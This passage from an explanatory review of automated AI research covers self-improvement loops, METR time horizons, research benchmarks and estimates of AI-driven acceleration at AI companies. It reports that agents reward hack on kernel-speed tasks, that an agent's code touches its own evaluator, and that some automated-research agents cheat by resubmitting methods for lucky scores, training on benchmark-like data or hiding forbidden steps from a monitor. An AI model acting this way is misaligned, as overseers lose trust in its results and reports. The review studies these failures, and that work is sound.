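Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on writing fast kernels, a kind of task that the loop had not used. The agents saw a kernel's speed in an isolated test, and the researchers then used the kernel in training a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in real training or lost more than half its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. The Innermost Loop's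 *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) gives the figures from Weco's first report as 63% and 34%.

There were only 38 cases, so the final agent's lead over the human-engineered one amounts to about three kernels. The drop from the starting agent is about nine. Hidden grading is a plausible cause of the drop, because it favours agents whose solutions work beyond the public test. The reminder in the final agent's prompts that a hidden test will decide the score may also have helped. But the paper does not identify which rewrites reduced the cheating, and it reports no comparison run with public grading.

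Hidden tests do not completely remove the problem. The agent in AIDE²'s outer loop could see the private grades of earlier versions, so over many rounds its proposals could become fitted to them. Random variation adds to the problem, because a version that gets a lucky grade becomes the starting point for later versions. The results on the four outside benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence of improvement than the rising grade.

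The run also shows how hard it is to keep an evaluator separate from the system it grades. One task's scoring program failed on every case whenever a single case crashed. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. The patch was legitimate, but some of the rise in the grade may have come from it rather than from better research. Because the agent's code could affect how the evaluation ran, a different patch could have inflated the grade.

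Other researchers restrict the search itself with a method called RRSI, described in 虎嗅网's review of the field, *递归自我改进* (2026). RRSI limits how much an agent's scaffold can change at once and adds a critic to look for changes that exploit a particular benchmark. It scored up to 6.0 points higher than an unrestricted search on the tasks used for selection and up to 4.3 points higher on unfamiliar ones.

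### The cost of checking improvements

Careful evaluation is expensive, and in AIDE² grading a rewrite cost much more than proposing it. Each agent made 100 runs on the held-out programming contests, with a limit of $5 per run, so testing one agent on that benchmark could cost up to $500. Srikanth and colleagues do not give a total cost for the eight-day run, but they describe a conclusive ignition test as prohibitively costly. Such a test would need many complete runs of the outer loop, each followed by tests of the final agent on outside benchmarks.

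This also applies to systems other than Weco's. 虎嗅网's review cites an analysis in which checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement loops. Cheaper language models would only partly reduce this cost, because running the tasks also takes computing time.

ELITE, a system from November 2026, shortens the search by not testing candidates on tasks along the way. It creates several modified versions of a coding agent, examines their code, and combines the changes that seem compatible. According to the same review, this raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% but took about 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took about 3.2 times as long. ELITE still checks that the code runs, and its developers had to run the benchmark at the end to find out whether the combined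 agent was better.

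## How well models carry out and judge AI research

The loops described so far automate a narrow part of AI research, in which people have already chosen the goal and the evaluator. Researchers also have to choose a question, plan experiments and decide whether to believe a result. Models now write code and run experiments well when the goal is clear. There is less evidence about their judgement, and that evidence is less favourable.

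### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR researchers introduced the measure because benchmark percentages say little about what a model could do at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proceed as follows:

1. They collect tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, mostly in software, from three-second questions about which file is a shell script to projects of around 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
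2. They time people who have the relevant skills but don't know the particular project. The team recorded over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and used the successful ones to estimate each task's length.
3. They run a model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

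Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is one half.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the task length is h / 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a b of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks, so a model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, since a model may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

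The recorded human times may be too short for the hardest tasks. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the people who failed would probably have needed more time than those who succeeded.

### A doubling time of under four months

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old set (METR 2026). *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons on the new set were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It included a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

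No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or again roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. That is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so models would reach it in about September 2027 if the new pace continued.

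The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR had overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. At the current pace, even a tenfold error would delay the date when models reach a given horizon by only about a year. The trend also doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Many other curves fit the success rates and still give exponential growth, according to a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

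Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) also describes a modelling mistake that, once corrected, shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. That is only about a month of progress at the current pace, but because the correction affected older models less, the mistake also distorted the estimated doubling time.

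A well-measured past trend also does not determine the future one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Part of the difficulty is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) explains that an AI model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Success on long tasks flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks, even if the model fails no more of them than before.

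Adding more long tasks would help, but people have to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Horizons on real research work

METR's tasks are tidier than most research. Each has complete instructions and an automatic score, and METR confirmed that at least one person could complete it. An employee's task often depends on unwritten knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A model that matches a contractor on a two-hour job may therefore save the maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. Models also did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length,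 but improved at a similar pace on both.

OpenAI has published success rates for the tasks its researchers give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share of two- to four-hour tasks agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formula converts these figures into rough horizons if we take three and six hours as the typical task lengths. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The formula fits exactly because there are only two figures for each month, so the fit does not test it, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations to much shorter tasks. Still, the calculation suggests that agents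 became much better at long tasks without a similar gain in reliability on short ones.

Naam (2026) centres a critique on this discrepancy in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The extrapolated horizons come from a general index of model capability, not from METR's own tests of the models, so conversion errors could explain part of the gap. METR's method also estimates horizons poorly at 80% success.

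METR's tasks also differ from the work researchers delegate to agents. Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which would keep success below 100% however good the agent was. Researchers may also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn to choose more suitable tasks, which would exaggerate it. Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can be left alone with a researcher's work for three days. The company data are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because the tasks changed along with the agents.

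Human help makes a large difference on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

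A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

### Research tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

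The jump from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up looks smaller when measured by the share of running time removed, which rises from 67% to 98%. The ratio is the better measure here, because someone with a fixed amount of computing can run 52 times as many of these experiments. But a company's main training code has much less room for speed-ups. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one kernel shortened a Gemini training run by about 1%. The human figure covers only a few hours of work, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month.

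Claude and its competitors do less well on a broader set of tasks. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers, ranging from choosing training data to building better evaluators. Each task comes with a working baseline, and the score is the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 points and scores 71%. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

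Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what skilled people would achieve in the same time. At least one target, zero loss, is also unreachable, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a baseline had a loss of 3.0 and the best possible predictor had 1.8, even flawless research would close only 40% of the gap to zero. This could explain part of the low pre-training score, but not the low average across tasks scored by accuracy.

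OpenAI also tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one number. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for its newest models, discusses the index right after the threat of AI self-improvement. OpenAI's November follow-up report, *The jagged frontier*, lists the index among the outputs of research, along with lines of code and experiments. A faster rise in such an index would show that successive models were improving faster, but not why, since extra computing power or more staff would raise it too. The index also does not separate skill at AI research from other skills.

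### Whole projects, from idea to result

In a larger experiment, described in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gave agents an open problem instead of a piece of code. The problem is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor is the weak model's own performance. The ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The measure is

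gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 90%, a method that reached 75% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with one another. They recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

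Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. Companies can buy that extra time, at about $22 an hour in this case, but because the agents had more time, the result does not show that an agent has better ideas than a person in the same number of hours. The methods also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that tries many methods on one small set-up may find one that works only there, much as the loops in the previous section overfitted to their evaluators. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents did not have to work out what counted as success.

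Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested for this kind of overfitting more thoroughly. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, such as deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

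1. read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far
2. chose a method and described it in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result
3. submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected any use of test data or of answers from a stronger model
4. trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip
5. sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and posted the score for the other agents

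The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, it would score zero.

On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and on almost every problem they did better in longer simulated conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the results did not generalise, so the people who assembled several different benchmarks for each problem contributed a good deal to the success.

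For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals on seven of the problems, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with some random error, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had almost nothing to beat there. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct, but read it as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

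They also compared 30 runs that started from a human proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human proposals did not help. This is weak evidence about the value of human ideas in general, because every agent had read the same survey of human research. It does suggest that the choice of starting point matters less than what the agent does next when results come back about every half hour.

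Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, mostly because an agent had cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, training on data that imitated the benchmark, or concealing a forbidden step.

### Judging ideas and results

Poor judgement is more dangerous when nobody can check the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even agents honestly trying to do the work well could produce a convincing body of research with systematic errors, which might lead people to trust an unsafe system.

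METR tested this kind of judgement by having models design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own researchers then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so the bar is presumably lower than usefulness. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because grades based on expert opinion are slow and expensive to collect.

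Results on mixed professional work are more favourable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A colleague's earlier attempt to automate his own job had failed on every task. However, the average covers very different kinds of work, and a research plan can meet most of the grading criteria and still address the wrong question.

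Anthropic studied smaller decisions, using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and about five months later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

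These percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the study included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher makes a poor choice in 10% of decisions and a model does so in 20%, independently. When the researcher chose badly, the model would still choose well 80% of the time, despite having worse judgement overall. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The rise of 13 points is about twice its standard error, so some improvement is likely. But the judge is from the same family as the models it compares and may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The study also concerns the next step in an investigation already under way, which is a smaller decision than choosing which investigation to start.

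### Taste or feedback

Researchers often call the missing ability "taste", a sense of which questions matter and which ideas are likely to work. Another explanation is that models do badly where feedback is slow or unclear. Reinforcement learning needs many answers that a program can mark, and a program can't mark a research proposal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

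Mathematics is the strongest evidence for the feedback explanation. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's solutions to open problems, along with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Solving an open problem also takes taste, because only a few of the possible constructions and intermediate results help. If models can learn to choose well among these, they do not lack the ability to choose in general. Checking mattered even in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

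The comparison with AI research is imperfect. An open problem in mathematics is already stated, and mathematicians have long agreed that it is worth solving, so a model does not have to decide what to prove. A correct proof also stays correct, whereas an AI experiment gives a noisy result that may not hold for a larger model, as happened with the agents that worked on weak supervision.

The agents in RSI Bench's pre-training tasks closed little of the gap even though they could run experiments and had a working baseline to compare against, so a lack of feedback does not easily explain their low scores. Chen and colleagues' agents also had experiments and scores, and they succeeded, possibly because their task was different in kind. Reducing a well-studied fault in a small model may need only a good combination of published techniques, which an agent can reach by many small improvements. Finding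 a better way to pre-train a model may not be possible in small steps, because half of the right idea can be worth nothing. The low scores may also be partly due to targets that no method could reach.

The time and money an experiment takes also limit how far faster models can help. Agents that train a small model for 30 minutes can test 150 methods within two days. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months and yields one result, so its developers have to choose most of what goes into it using small experiments and judgement. If good judgement about small experiments carries over to large ones, models could learn it from the small ones. Otherwise, they would have to learn from the few large runs that companies can afford, as people do now.

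For now, people at OpenAI make most of these choices themselves. In the company's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, so there are few cases for judging how well they would do it. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training.

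## How much AI is speeding up research inside AI companies

An agent that completes long tasks on METR's tests may still save a company little time if people have to check its work or wait for experiments to finish. The important quantity for the pace of AI progress is uplift, which is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Companies publish a lot of data on how much their staff use AI, but uplift is harder to measure because it depends on what the same people would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

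### Code and agent use

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its 2024 level.

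Anthropic describes the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their quality. Easier coding also encourages people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not have been done without Claude, so the fixes were useful but did not replace four years of work that someone would otherwise have done.

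Many but not all of Anthropic's staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code. Merged code has passed some form of review, but Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Human maintainers can be stricter than automatic checks. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and makes standard economic assumptions about how coding and other work combine. A textbook version of such a model is

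output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the share of a researcher's time that goes into coding. In this model the share stays the same when coding gets faster, so eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^a. That is 2.8 if coding takes half the time, 2 if it takes a third and 1.5 if it takes a fifth. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and a share of one third gives 1.6. The assumption about quality therefore matters a great deal, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

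OpenAI's data show even faster growth, but in AI use rather than finished code. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses the coding agent Codex. The number of tokens Codex and ChatGPT produced each month for the median researcher grew more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a similar rate for a recent period, with the value of researchers' agent use doubling monthly.

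These figures measure an input to research. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI also produced 13 times as many tokens in June as in November, but probably did not get 13 times as much work done. An agent generates tokens when it reasons at length or fails and starts again, as well as when it succeeds. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

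### What employees estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much AI helped them. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall picture plausible.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is much more sceptical. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the uplift at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and calls both numbers low-confidence guesses. Redwood thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would give an answer nearer to 1.5x than 4x. It also criticises Anthropic because the safety documentation for Mythos reports a fourfold gain with almost no detail about the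 survey, such as the exact question or how long people spent answering.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of uplift, which can give very different numbers for the same person. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on meetings and planning. In the other 20, the employee directs agents that write code a person would need 140 hours to write, but only 60 hours' worth of that code is valuable and the rest adds almost nothing.

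| Meaning of uplift | Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Current work | How many times longer would the same work have taken without AI? | 4 |
| Serial labour | How many times faster would the employee have to do everything, without AI, to be equally useful? | 2 |
| Parallel labour | How many times as many such employees, without AI, would be equally useful? | More than 2 |
| Share of work | What fraction of the code does AI write? | All of it |

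The number for parallel labour is higher than the number for serial labour because two people working side by side usually achieve less than one person working at double speed. Anthropic's question excluded projects that staff took on only because they had AI, but it did not exclude low-value code within a project, so a respondent could honestly answer 4 even if AI had only doubled the value of their work.

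METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

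Staff estimates have since gone up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold uplift from the company's internal models. These reports have the same weakness as the March poll, because they compare a person's present work with how they imagine it would go without the models.

### Trials with and without AI

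A randomised trial measures AI's effect on speed instead of relying on people's estimates. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers thought AI made them faster, but they took 19% longer with it (METR now rounds this to 20%). They misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is the main reason to distrust a poll like Anthropic's.

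The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI companies today. METR collected the data between February and June 2025, so they reflect the AI tools of that time, and the participants were working on open-source software rather than AI research.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. By February 2026 it considered the results unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part, as they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

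Some developers who did take part withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, which can lower the measured speed-up. For example, if two tasks each take six hours by hand, and with AI one takes two hours and the other five, AI cuts the total from 12 hours to 7, a speed-up of 1.7. If the developer withholds the first task, the measured speed-up is only 1.2.

Running agents in parallel also makes it harder to measure how long each task takes. A developer who runs three agents on three tasks for an hour may record an hour for each task, although each took only 20 minutes of the developer's time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data still suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, and the true effect is probably larger than the raw numbers show. The direction of the effect has changed since early 2025, but the trial cannot determine its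 size. Such trials are also becoming harder to run as the effect grows, because more developers refuse to work without AI.

Researchers can also count results instead of hours. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such counts do not depend on people's estimates of their own speed, but they could rise for other reasons, such as more people searching. Public records also leave out improvements that AI companies keep secret, so measuring the pace inside a company requires the company's own data.

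### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use among the data. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

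Anthropic invited METR and had the right to redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

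METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read too much acceleration into the data.

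### How the capability index measures progress

The main public evidence for the estimate is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers need such an index to connect scores on old, easy tests with scores on newer, harder ones, because a test can no longer measure progress once models score nearly 100% on it.

Epoch AI explains the usual method for a related index that it built from mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

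P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for time horizons. The number a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. With a equal to 1, it is 88% for a model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, and the researchers then rescale the abilities. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

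METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later rate was about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means only that the score gains twice as many points a year. One way to interpret those points is through time horizons, because the horizon doubles at regular intervals when the index rises steadily. If that relationship holds, a slope 1.9 times as steep would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months METR measured. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is rough because the time horizons include other companies' models and their seven-month trend goes back to 2019.

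The estimate also varied with how METR analysed the data, from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz reports that recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier version published with one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue, as one could from public models alone, that Anthropic's progress made a single leap with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old pace. Those that came after Mythos Preview are also above the old trend and still rising.

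### Where the faster trend begins

A leap could still account for part of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. One version, which allowed for a leap at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, fit the data well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Another, which assumed that researchers needed ten weeks to benefit from the new model, gave a slope 1.69 times the old one. dprkay hypothesizes that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

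These fits are rough because they come from a published chart with few points and large error bars. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. They are probably different versions of the same models, in which case they add less information than two separate models would.

Nobody fixed October 2025 as the starting point before seeing the scores, and choosing the date at which a noisy line appears to bend tends to make the bend look sharper than it is. Anthropic's staff also did not use Mythos until 2026, so if AI caused the acceleration from the beginning, earlier and weaker models must have been responsible. METR avoids this difficulty by giving factors other than AI a larger role in late 2025.

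### Compute, hiring and reinforcement learning

The simplest alternative explanation would be faster growth in computing power, since bigger training runs produce better models. Lorica reports that METR is confident this is not the cause. METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute, so its judgement is some evidence, although outsiders cannot check it. Researchers may still have had more computing power for experiments, which would have let them test more ideas without enlarging the final training run.

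Hiring more researchers could also speed up progress. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring. One considered it the biggest factor in the acceleration, and the other put it among the top two. A third favoured a factor unrelated to AI assistance, which Anthropic redacted.

The most developed alternative explanation comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who replied to METR's findings in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may have had the same cause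 as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later.

Epoch AI's analysis in April 2026 found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. A separate trend line for reasoning models fit those three best, starting higher and rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Training methods can therefore double the rate of progress without much help from AI. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the analysis had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

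METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025, but claims that AI is now the main reason it has continued. This is harder to establish from the public data because OpenAI's line also stayed steep after 2024, at first without capable agents, so a lasting increase in speed does not by itself show that AI is doing the research.

OpenAI's researchers now use agents very heavily, so if agents roughly double a company's progress, OpenAI's scores should have started rising faster a second time. nostalgebraist sees no second speedup in the public data. This counts against the view that agents are the main cause, but does not refute it. The data are sparse and omit unreleased models. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have begun to fade at OpenAI just as agents started to help, which could have kept its rate of improvement steady.

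### Tuning to benchmarks

A capability index can rise faster than general ability if a company trains its models more closely on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A constant amount of this training would raise every score without changing the slope much, so it would have to increase over time to create a false appearance of acceleration. This is possible, since companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and most benchmarks also use tasks that are easy to check.

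METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned than others, but their tuning could still have increased recently. METR partly meets the objection by limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The acceleration may be real on those tasks and weaker on work without a clear answer, where the evidence in the last section was less favourable to AI.

dprkay raises a further doubt, that the index may have a tendency to produce straight lines. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train their models in response to the benchmarks. If so, a straight line followed by a steeper straight line may partly reflect the habits of people who write tests.

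### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

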